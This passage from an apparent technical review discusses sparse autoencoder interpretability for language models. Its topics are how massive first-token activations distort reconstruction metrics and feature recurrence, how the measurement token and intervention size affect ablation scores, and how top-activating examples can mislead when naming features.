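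Gao and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed first tokens with low normalised error, but the downstream loss was worse for these tokens than for later ones. One likely reason is that the massive component makes up most of the activation's length, while the small remainder contains the information about which token it was. An SAE can lose most of that remainder with hardly any effect on the normalised error, but the model needs it to predict the second token.

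### Released SAEs with and without PC1

Delisle and Tan also computed content FVU for other public releases. They excluded start, end and padding tokens for the *Gemma Scope* releases and *Llama Scope*, and scored OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs on normalised activations, as in training. These are examples from middle layers:

| | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.206 | 0.257 |
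| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| *Gemma Scope 2*, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| *Llama Scope*, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.177 | 0.182 |

The gap is small for most of these SAEs because their usual preprocessing already removes or shrinks the massive activations. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE, content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU on normalised activations but 10.9 times on the original ones. *Gemma Scope 2* is the exception, with a much lower total FVU in the table than the Gemma 2 2B SAE but a slightly higher content FVU. Its ratio of 2.2 implies that PC1 still holds over half the variance after the special tokens are removed.

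The length of the test texts can matter as much as the choice of SAE. One public SAE for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 0.024 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.119 on texts of 2,049. Content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178, so the SAE was no worse on long texts. Total FVU rose because first tokens were rarer in the long texts and PC1's share of the variance dropped from 88% to 33%. Average error can therefore rise with text length even when later tokens are no harder to reconstruct.

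### Important features that don't recur

Massive activations also influence which features an SAE learns, most visibly when researchers train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. An SAE with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them with a second run. They found the same problem in three language models and with several SAE designs. They concluded that SAE features are a useful way to break up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

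In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the features with the largest effects were less likely than random ones to recur in another run, although one might expect the model to constrain them more tightly. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature from another run. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The results were much the same in four models of similar or larger size, Qwen-2.5-7B and three sizes of Pythia.

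The cause is that squared error doesn't determine how an SAE should build PC1. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $a$ the size of the massive activation. One feature along $v$ with strength $a$ reproduces it exactly. So do two features

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad \text{each with strength } \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The parts along $u$ cancel, leaving $a\,v$. The squared error is zero for every angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$, and TopK doesn't penalise the second feature as long as the total stays within its limit.

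At $\theta = 60°$, the two directions are $0.5v + 0.87u$ and $0.5v - 0.87u$, and both features have strength $a$. Another run could use a direction $u'$ that is perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. Its features would have a cosine of only 0.25 with those from the first run, so none would count as shared, even though both SAEs reconstruct the same thing equally well.

The example also shows why such features rank so high. Ablating one of the pair removes half of the massive component and leaves the other feature's part along $u$ uncancelled. With $a = 3000$, this uncancelled part adds an error of about 2,600 in a direction unrelated to the text. The model's loss rises sharply because the ablation disrupts how the two SAE features combine.

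Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. To test the explanation, they split each important feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. In GPT-2, removing only the perpendicular parts reproduced 97.5% of the combined effect of the top 50 features, while removing only the parts along PC1 reproduced about 1%. The explanation is less complete in Llama 3.1 8B, where the perpendicular parts reproduced 71%.

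The result applies only to the highest-ranked features, not to important features in general. Among GPT-2's 300 most important features, 60% recurred, compared with 47% for the whole SAE. But researchers who look for circuits or choose features to edit usually start with the highest-ranked ones.

Sharing among the top features also depends on how and where importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with another of its own non-zero activations, instead of zero, sharing among the top 50 was 83% for GPT-2 but only 27.5% for Pythia-1.4B. A simpler change was to leave the first position out of the loss used for the ranking. In ten GPT-2 runs, this raised sharing from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

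Tiles make up too little of an SAE to explain most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. Removing PC1 before training only lowered the sharing rate of the whole GPT-2 SAE from 47% to 44%. The two papers' figures are also not directly comparable, because Delisle and Tan used much narrower SAEs and trained them on the residual stream.

### Why an L1 penalty makes them recur

The L1 penalty increases with total strength, so it can differ between solutions that have the same squared error. With directions of length one, the pair of features above has a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees this is $2a$, twice the strength needed with a single feature along $v$. The aligned feature therefore produces an isolated PC1 component with the smallest L1 penalty.

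Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Content FVU hardly changed, going from 0.1394 to 0.1387, and neither did L0, which went from 64 to 63.5.

With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. Of them, 72% now recurred, compared with 3% before. The two-feature example suggests that partly aligned features would instead become rare, because one aligned feature would replace each set of tiles. The penalty therefore led different runs to build PC1 in nearly the same way, but still from many features.

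SAEs that use ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK shared 95–100% of their top 50 features in all eight models tested. Their sharing rates across all features were also higher, at 78% for GPT-2 compared with 47% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which, like TopK, don't penalise activation strength, shared only 17.5% and 11.5% of their top features in GPT-2.

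An L1 penalty causes shrinkage, and its weight can also be hard to tune. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs with a different limit on gradient size, the same weight that had worked well left an average of only 0.05 features active per token.

### What training on the output leaves out

The squared-error SAEs of Braun and colleagues also devoted many features to PC1. On their map of layer 10 of GPT-2, these features occupied a region that held 593 features from the squared-error SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE. The 593 had no common meaning, though some were interpretable, but their decoder directions all pointed partly away from PC1.

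At the first token, the downstream SAE reproduced the PC1 component almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction. At later tokens, its correlation was only 0.262, while the squared-error SAE preserved the component accurately.

Braun and colleagues tested whether the lost information mattered by replacing the PC1 component at every later token with one from a later token in another text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other of the first 30 principal components. At ordinary tokens, squared error therefore rewards an SAE for reconstructing a value that hardly affects the model's output.

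PC1 could still be important despite the small effect, because the replacement left the first token alone and used typical values everywhere else. Delisle and Tan's results for GPT-2 are consistent with this, since averaging PC1 at each position hardly changed the loss but averaging it over all tokens raised the loss by 0.8. Qwen's loss rose by almost 2 even with per-position averages, so training on the output might have to preserve PC1 at many more tokens in that model.

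The 593 features also show a limit of the L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues trained their squared-error SAE with an L1 penalty, and it still had hundreds of features partly aligned with PC1, as did Delisle and Tan's penalised SAEs. An L1 penalty can make such features recur without freeing the capacity they use.

At the first token, the choice of loss also affects the length of the reconstruction. These are the ratios of reconstruction length to activation length there:

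| | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pure KL | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Downstream | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The pure-KL SAEs shrank the massive activation by a factor of 6 to 12 but raised the loss about as little as the local SAEs did. Layer normalisation removes most of the effect of this shrinkage, as it does at other tokens. The downstream SAEs at layers 6 and 10 kept the activation at its full length, probably because the squared error at later layers would otherwise be enormous at that token.

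### Leaving out tokens

The simplest repair is to drop the first token. Noël recommends removing special tokens before computing any score that averages over positions. Whether this is enough depends on where a model has its massive activations. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance on texts of up to 128 tokens:

| | All tokens | Without the first token | Without first and special tokens |
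|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping one token per text solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS token. It barely helps in Qwen or Pythia, or in Llama without a BOS token, because other tokens in the text have massive activations too.

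A norm filter excludes activations above a certain length, so it catches these tokens at any position. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without activations longer than ten times the median. On the remaining tokens, content FVU improved slightly in GPT-2, from 0.136 to 0.134, but worsened in Qwen, from 0.278 to 0.343. The larger problem appears when someone runs the SAE on whole texts, because it was not trained to reconstruct the attention sinks. Researchers who use such an SAE should keep the original activations at the filtered tokens.

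### Changing the activations or the ranking

Other repairs keep every token but rescale the activations or remove PC1 from them. Removing PC1, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, takes three steps. They subtract the PC1 component from each centred activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the original component back to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \text{SAE}\big(x - \mu - (v^\top(x-\mu))\,v\big) + (v^\top (x-\mu))\,v$$

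The model still receives the exact PC1 value that its attention sinks depend on, and the SAE no longer has to reconstruct that value from features. This leaves PC1 unexplained by the SAE, but PC1 is only one number per token.

They compared the repairs using all tokens and undid any rescaling before scoring. The version of bypass below has 63 active features, so that together with the PC1 value it uses as many numbers as the standard SAE:

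| | GPT-2, content FVU | GPT-2, loss | Qwen, content FVU | Qwen, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Norm filter in training | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |
| Per-token normalisation | 0.138 | 4.129 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Bypass | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |

Whitening and bypass both cut Qwen's content error by almost 40%. Bypass also lowered total FVU, but whitening more than doubled it. Per-token normalisation made Qwen's reconstructions worse on both measures, even though it reduces the gap between total and content FVU when researchers score SAEs on normalised activations.

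Bypass improves reconstruction modestly in most models. With 64 active features plus the PC1 value, it lowered content FVU by 0.8–4.9% in eight models and by 33.9% in Qwen. It reduced the loss increase by 44% in Qwen and by 1–11% in the others. The 8% reduction in GPT-2 may not be reliable, since its loss did not improve in the comparison in the table.

Qwen gains so much because its standard SAE used much of its capacity on PC1. In Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1 at tokens with massive activations. At ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen.

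Bypass has a larger effect on which features recur. Sharing among the top 50 features rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2, from 6% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen.

Researchers who already have an SAE can get nearly the same improvement without retraining. They compute PC1 and exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with it is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7–3.9% of live features and raised sharing among the top 50 to 77.5–96%. It doesn't improve the scores, because the reconstructions don't change.

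A ranking without tiles is also more useful for editing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and used them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Features from the original ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With PC1-aligned features excluded, the success rates were 9%, 32% and 4% respectively. Features from every ranking failed in Pythia-160M, so reproducible features are not necessarily useful.

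### Models and layers without the problem

In Gemma 2, where PC1 holds 70–78% of the variance, the most important features already recur. Of the top 50, 87% recur in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model, compared with 58% of all features. The problem also disappears at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 recur.

Gemma 2 still shows some effects, however. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, its total FVU understated content FVU by a factor of 3 to 5. Its important features also recur less when researchers rank them with a common shortcut, multiplying each feature's strength by the gradient of the loss, instead of by ablation. For Gemma 2 9B, the shortcut gave a sharing rate of only 16% among the top 50 features. Bypass raised the rate to 46.5%, still below the rate for the whole SAE.

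### What removing PC1 does not improve

Most of an SAE's other weaknesses remain after bypass. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, 32–56% of all features still had no match in another run, and the SAEs left 11–28% of the content variance unexplained. The accuracy of classifiers using 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model.

Automated interpretability scores improved mainly where tiles had filled the top of the ranking. The score is the probability that a language model, given the explanation, rates a passage where the feature is active above one where it isn't, so 0.5 is chance. For Pythia-1.4B's 100 most important features, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one model explaining and another scoring, and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the two swapped roles. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with the first arrangement. Scores for randomly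 chosen features changed little in any model.

Removing PC1 also did little for DINOv2, a model that processes images. PC1 held 96% of the variance, and content FVU was 26 times total FVU. Bypass lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the sharing rate for all features fell from 29% to 17%. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens that can hold the extreme values, PC1 held only 4% of the variance. Total FVU was 0.428, compared with 0.013 without registers, but content FVU was 0.441, compared with 0.343. Most of the apparent drop in quality therefore came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

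## The token at which a feature's causal effect is measured

Delisle and Tan's ranking of important features changed when they left the first position out of the loss. The choice of token also matters for ablations of ordinary features at ordinary tokens. Noël ablates feature $i$ at a single token $t$ and reads the KL divergence there:

$$\text{KL}_t = D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid h_t - f_i(x_t)\,d_i)\big)$$

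A feature has a different $\text{KL}_t$ at every token where it is active. In the *Gemma Scope* SAEs that Noël examined, a typical feature was active at about 100 tokens of the test text. Researchers customarily measure the effect at the token where the feature is strongest. Noël traces this custom to neuroscience, where researchers characterise a neuron by the stimulus that excites it most.

Under this practice, the SAE being tested determines the token at which the effect is measured, because its encoder computes the feature's strength at each token. Suppose two SAEs each have a feature for legal language, with the same decoder direction, but the feature is strongest on "plaintiff" in the first SAE and on "court" in the second. If removing it gives a KL divergence of 0.30 at "plaintiff" and 0.05 at "court", the first SAE's feature looks six times as important. The two features might have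 had identical effects if the researcher had measured both at the same token.

### How often two SAEs have the same strongest token

Noël trained six TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and another six on layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B. The six SAEs in each set had the same starting weights and trained on the same 12 million tokens. One used the default settings, and each of the others changed one thing. Two kept their decoder directions close to the random starting values, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.9. The remaining three used a learning rate ten times lower, 41 active features instead of 82, and a different order of training texts, respectively.

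Noël can compare features by number because all six SAEs start from the same weights, so feature 500 begins as the same direction in each. In SAEs with different random seeds, features with the same number would not correspond.

On 384 test texts of 512 tokens each, two SAEs had the same strongest token for an average of 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. The Gemma 2 2B figure is about four times the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where each feature was active. Even so, the usual practice of measuring each feature's effect at its strongest token would compare effects at different tokens for most features.

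More test text made the agreement worse, because it offered more tokens to choose from:

| Test texts | Same strongest token, Gemma 2 2B | Same strongest token, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

Noël found the same problem in SAEs that Google had trained at full scale. He tested six *Gemma Scope* SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with three widths and two sparsity targets. These SAEs don't share starting weights, so Noël matched features whose decoder directions were each other's nearest neighbours. Across the 15 pairs of SAEs, the strongest token was the same for 30–48% of matched features.

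Agreement rose with the similarity of the directions, from about 11% for features with a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6 to 52–60% for those above 0.9. Even nearly identical features therefore often had different strongest tokens. Only 3.9% of matched features had a cosine between 0.5 and 0.6, while 34.7% were above 0.9.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the tokens

Noël divided the variance of the measured effects into components to test whether a feature has about the same effect at every token. If it does, the choice of token at which to measure the effect matters little.

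Suppose two features have effects of 8 and 4 in one SAE and 6 and 2 in another. Both effects are smaller in the second SAE, but the first feature's effect is still larger by 4. If the effects in the second SAE were instead 2 and 6, the difference between the SAEs would depend on the feature. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a researcher would take it to mean that different features matter in the two SAEs.

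Noël measured this interaction in two ways. The first followed the usual practice of choosing up to six tokens for each feature from each SAE's own activations. The second used the same tokens for all six SAEs. To choose them, Noël found the feature's lowest activation across the six SAEs at each token, then took the tokens where this minimum was highest. This required new measurements, because only 49 of the 5,436 feature-token pairs in the first set were common to all six SAEs.

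| Model | Tokens | Interaction, share of variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Each SAE's own | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Shared | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Each SAE's own | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Shared | 2.4% | 0.767 |

The reliability is an estimate of how well the results would carry over to other SAEs. If $v_F$ is the variance between features, $v_I$ the interaction and $v_T$ the remaining variance between tokens, it equals

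$$\frac{v_F}{v_F + v_I + v_T/6}$$

A smaller interaction raises this number automatically. As Noël points out, the last column is therefore not separate evidence.

An earlier run on Gemma 2 2B shows most clearly how much the token matters. Differences between tokens, for the same feature in the same SAE, made up 67.4% of the variance. Differences between features made up 16.9%, the interaction 12.5% and overall differences between SAEs 3.2%. The run used 96 texts and measured each SAE at its own tokens. Noël first concluded from it that causal importance is not a property of the feature, but withdrew the conclusion because the SAEs had been compared at different tokens. The share due to tokens also varies, and the reliability figures in the table imply that it is roughly half among the features tested there.

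"Position" in these results means a particular token in a particular text, and how far into the text it comes matters little. Relative position, feature strength and the token's rank by strength together explained only 0.5% of the variance between tokens. A possible reason comes from the quadratic approximation to KL divergence, in which the effect of a small ablation at token $t$ is about $\tfrac12 f_i(x_t)^2\, d_i^\top G_t\, d_i$, where the sensitivity matrix $G_t$ depends on the context. If a feature has similar strengths at its six strongest tokens, most of the variation in its effect across them must come from $G_t$. Noël did not test this explanation.

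### Objections to the experiment

The shared-token test works only for features that are active in all six SAEs at a common token. This left 55% of the features tested in Gemma 2 2B and 35% in Gemma 3 1B, and fewer once Noël required six such tokens per feature. The filter cannot by itself create the difference in the table, because both rows for each model use the same features. But the test can't correct the measurement for the excluded features, because they have no common token at which to compare the SAEs. Before the filter, the interaction was 18.4% and 24.8%, so these were the features where the SAEs disagreed most.

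The rule for choosing shared tokens might also favour agreement, since it avoids tokens where a feature is strong in some SAEs and weak in others. Noël tested this with a second rule, in a test specified in advance. The second rule collected the strongest tokens from every SAE, kept those where the feature was active in all six, and ranked them by average strength. The interaction stayed at 0.0% in Gemma 2 2B but was 6.3% in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 2.4% under the first rule and 11.9% with each SAE's own tokens. About half the improvement in Gemma 3 1B therefore depended on the rule. With only 36 features left in that model, the gain in reliability was no longer distinguishable from zero.

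A more serious doubt is whether the analysis correctly separates disagreement between SAEs from noise. When each SAE has its own six tokens, a feature's average effect differs between SAEs partly because the tokens differ. A standard calculation corrects for this by subtracting a sixth of the variance between tokens from the apparent interaction. When the SAEs share tokens, a token that produces unusually large effects tends to do so in all six SAEs, so it adds nothing to the apparent interaction. Subtracting the same amount would then remove too much.

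If Noël's analysis makes this subtraction in both cases, the subtraction could account for most of the result. Going by the reliability figures, variance between tokens was about 47% of the total in Gemma 2 2B and 58% in Gemma 3 1B when the tokens were shared. A sixth of each is about 8 and 10 percentage points, close to the reported falls in the interaction of 7.6 and 9.5 points. Noël's code and data are public, so a reanalysis that treats the tokens as common to all six SAEs could settle the matter. The figures on how often SAEs have the same strongest token don't depend on this calculation. Comparing SAEs on shared tokens would also still be fairer, because it puts both SAEs in the same contexts.

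The same feature number may not refer to the same feature after training, either. In a pair of SAEs that Noël trained, directions that were free to move ended up with a median cosine of only 0.23 to their starting values, compared with 0.80 in the constrained SAE. A direction that has moved that far can have a cosine of at most 0.77 with one that has stayed at 0.80 from the same starting value, and at most 0.63 with one that has stayed at 0.90. Delisle and Tan required 0.7 for a match, so the 0.63 would not qualify. This may partly explain why agreement was lower in Noël's SAEs than in the *Gemma Scope* pairs, which Noël matched after training.

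Noël's SAEs also trained on 12 million tokens, while the *Gemma Scope* SAEs trained on billions. The *Gemma Scope* test shows that full-scale SAEs have different strongest tokens too, but it can't show whether using shared tokens would remove their disagreements, because that analysis needs common starting weights. All the models are from the Gemma family. The results concern only methods that ablate a feature and report the size of the effect. Noël makes no claim about scores based on replacing features, such as RAVEL.

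### Dividing by the size of the intervention

Ablating a strong feature changes the activation more than ablating a weak one. The change has length $\|f_i d_i\|$, which equals the feature's strength when $d_i$ has length one. In Noël's measurements, the median length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Comparing raw effects between rare and frequent features therefore partly means comparing small interventions with large ones.

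This can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of features in a trained SAE with similarly frequent features in an untrained one with random weights. The score was the median ratio between a trained feature's effect and an untrained feature's effect, taken over all pairs:

| Measure | Median ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 |
| KL divergence divided by length of the change | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 |

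The trained features had about a third less effect than random ones by the first measure, but about two thirds more by the second. Both results were statistically significant, and the features, model and text were the same for both measures.

Neither measure is simply wrong. The raw effect measures how much the feature contributes to the prediction at its actual strength, so that strength should count. The normalised effect measures how much the model responds to a change of a given size along the feature's direction.

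Dividing by length also doesn't fully correct for the size of the change. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so doubling a feature's strength would still double the normalised effect. For the large changes that Lee and Heimersheim tested, the divergence grew roughly in proportion to length, so the division would work better. Researchers can check which case applies by ablating half the feature's contribution as well as all of it.

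A large change to an activation can also have hardly any effect on the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ablated features in Gemma 2 9B while it completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. They had ranked the features by how their activations varied with the model's answers. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Ablating the top feature changed the activation four times as much but barely changed that probability. They chose this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

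Another way to control for size is to compare each feature with one of similar size at the same token. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each feature that has a clear meaning with one that has none. Both are active at the same position of the same prompt, and the lengths of their decoder directions differ by no more than 5%. This keeps the context the same for both ablations, but it controls fully for size only if the two features also activate about equally strongly there.

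### Features for a single token

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that are active mainly on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". For the ablations, they found these features by comparing decoder directions with the model's token embeddings, then measured how much ablating them lowered the model's score for the matching token. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the reduction was significantly larger than when they ablated other features of similar strength.

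The size of the effect differed between SAEs. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features for the same token in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B. Ablating a feature changed its token's rank among the model's predictions by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK SAEs and 196 with *Gemma Scope*, whose SAEs use JumpReLU. For "al", as in "et al.", ablating the feature at layer 22 lowered the score by 2.72 in one SAE and 0.38 in the other.

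Cho and colleagues conclude that the rule that selects the active features doesn't explain the difference on its own, which leaves other parts of the training recipe as possible explanations. When they compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, the order was reversed, with an average change in rank of 200 for TopK and 311 for JumpReLU over 142 matched pairs.

In TopK SAEs, the measured effect depends partly on the number of active features. At the same layer, ablating a feature lowered its token's score by 0.152 in an SAE with 25 active features and by 0.036 in one with 100. With fewer active features, each one accounts for more of the activation, so removing it lowers the score more. Noël saw the same pattern in the SAE limited to 41 active features. JumpReLU SAEs showed no such trend, with reductions of about 0.04 at all three sparsity levels.

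Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value after ablation, which would suggest that other features also represented the token. It did for 96–98% of features with *Llama Scope*, compared with 62–71% with *Gemma Scope* on the two Gemma 2 models and 91% on Gemma 3 1B. The *Llama Scope* SAEs were for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the difference could come from the language models rather than the SAEs.

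Both of Noël's concerns apply here, though less strongly. Cho and colleagues measured each control feature at the tested feature's positions, so the comparison within an SAE is sound. Between SAEs, matching by token ensures that both features respond to the same word, but that word occurs in many contexts. The size of the intervention may matter more. Two JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer gave very different effects, and Cho and colleagues suggest that *Gemma Scope*'s effects were smaller because its decoder directions have length one. Their results are good evidence that a causal score from one SAE may not hold for another, but they don't establish how much of the difference would remain if the interventions were equally large and made at the same tokens.

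### What published papers report

Noël checked five papers that ablate single features and report the size of the effect: separate papers by Bricken, Gao and Cho and their colleagues, an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and a study of feature circuits. Noël found no statement in any of them that the effect was normalised by the size of the intervention. The Claude study measured the effect at one token chosen by hand, and Noël found no measurement position stated in the other four.

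This finding covers only what papers report. Noël expects that some researchers controlled for these choices without writing it down, and an earlier draft of Noël's own paper also left out the token position.

Some of the blanks are open to dispute. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) treats the same feature at two token positions as two separate parts of the computation. When all the sentences have the same structure, it averages a feature's effect at matching positions. For other texts, it adds up the effects over all positions and then averages over texts. Both methods avoid relying on the token where the feature is strongest. Bricken and colleagues also avoided choosing a token by ablating a feature throughout a passage, and Cho and colleagues matched their controls by strength and position.

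Gao and colleagues' description is closer to what Noël criticises. They ablated, one at a time, the features active at a particular token, but did not say how they chose that token. Their method still differs from the usual practice of searching for the token that activates each feature most strongly, because it starts from a token and tests the features active there.

### A protocol for reporting ablations

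Noël recommends stating where each feature was ablated and at how many tokens. When comparing SAEs, researchers should also measure them all at the same tokens, which Noël says takes one line of code. They should divide the effect by the length of the change. Publishing both the raw and normalised effects would be more informative, because they measure different things. Noël's advice about leaving out special tokens is part of the same protocol.

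The protocol also includes reporting results across several reasonable training choices. Noël compared features from SAEs with free decoders and SAEs whose decoders were kept near their random starting values. The free decoder's features had 1.11 times the effect of the constrained decoder's when the constraint was a cosine of 0.8, and 1.36 times when it was 0.9. Changing other settings as well produced ratios from 1.01 to 2.30. A paper that published only one of these comparisons could report almost no advantage for free decoders or a very large one.

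Researchers should also say at which token they measure the effect, since attention can carry it to later tokens. Noël measured the KL divergence three tokens after the ablation as a fraction of its value at the ablated token. In Gemma 2 2B, this fraction was 0.38 at layer 5, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.08 at layer 19 and 0.02 at layer 24. Measuring only at the ablated token therefore misses much more of the effect in early and middle layers than in late ones.

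The token at which a feature is read can determine whether the feature appears to matter at all. Guo and colleagues ablate features at every position except the first and measure the model's answer at the end. They show that a linear probe reading only the final token predicts no effect for a feature that is never active there, even if the feature influences the answer from an earlier token.

Redundant features and the choice of readout affect the size of a result more than its direction. If an SAE has several nearly identical features, ablating one leaves much of the information in place. Features whose directions align with the model's output vocabulary tend to score higher on KL divergence, but this tendency was about a third as strong when Noël counted only whether the model's top prediction changed. The top prediction changed in at most 11% of ablations, so the weaker relationship could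 partly be due to a lack of data.

### One number or a distribution

If a feature's effect varies so much between tokens, a single score may be the wrong thing to publish. Noël suggests three alternatives: the full distribution of effects over tokens, an average weighted by feature strength, or a separate estimate for each kind of context. The weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,\text{KL}_t}{\sum_t f_i(x_t)}$$

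Suppose a feature is active at three tokens, with strengths of 10, 8 and 2 and causal effects of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.30. Its score is 0.05 at the strongest token, 0.25 as a plain average and 0.215 as an average weighted by strength. Both averages depend on the SAE, because its encoder determines which tokens are included and, for the weighted average, how much each one counts. Only a set of tokens chosen independently of the SAEs avoids this dependence, but many features would be inactive at most of those tokens.

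A measure of spread would preserve some of the information about variation that an average loses. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) divides the standard deviation of an effect's size across contexts by the mean size. Two features with the same average effect would then score differently if one worked consistently and the other only in a few contexts.

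Even a full distribution of effect sizes doesn't show how the feature changes the predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated each feature in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's score for every vocabulary token. They used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Few features changed the scores in the same direction each time.

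Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied along a small number of directions, while features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt mostly had effects with no simple common structure. Hoang and colleagues point out that this is expected of a copying feature, because the word it helps to predict changes with the prompt. Such a feature could have the same KL divergence in every context while raising the probability of a different word each time, so a separate estimate for each context would be more useful than a distribution of effect sizes.

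Noël proposes choosing the summary that is most stable across SAEs for the same amount of computation. Stability alone could be misleading, because if all SAEs use the same tokens, some of their agreement will come from how sensitive the model's predictions are at those tokens, whichever feature a researcher ablates. A useful control would compare unrelated features that are active at the same tokens. A good summary should agree much more closely for matching features than for unrelated ones.

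## The tokens from which a feature is interpreted

A feature can be active at many thousands of tokens, but the person or language model that names it usually sees only a few dozen. Here too, researchers often choose the tokens where the feature is strongest.

### A clear pattern that depends on the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the strongest examples can be misleading. They read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in BERT, an older language model. On Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently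 given the neuron the wrong name.

Pairs of annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns.

Random directions in activation space showed patterns as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets of top examples. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the topic changes with the dataset.

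The study used neurons, and only one activation per sentence, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. SAE features may have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, since training makes them sparse. In both cases, the remedy is to check a name on several datasets. Still, for 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more often than chance would produce.

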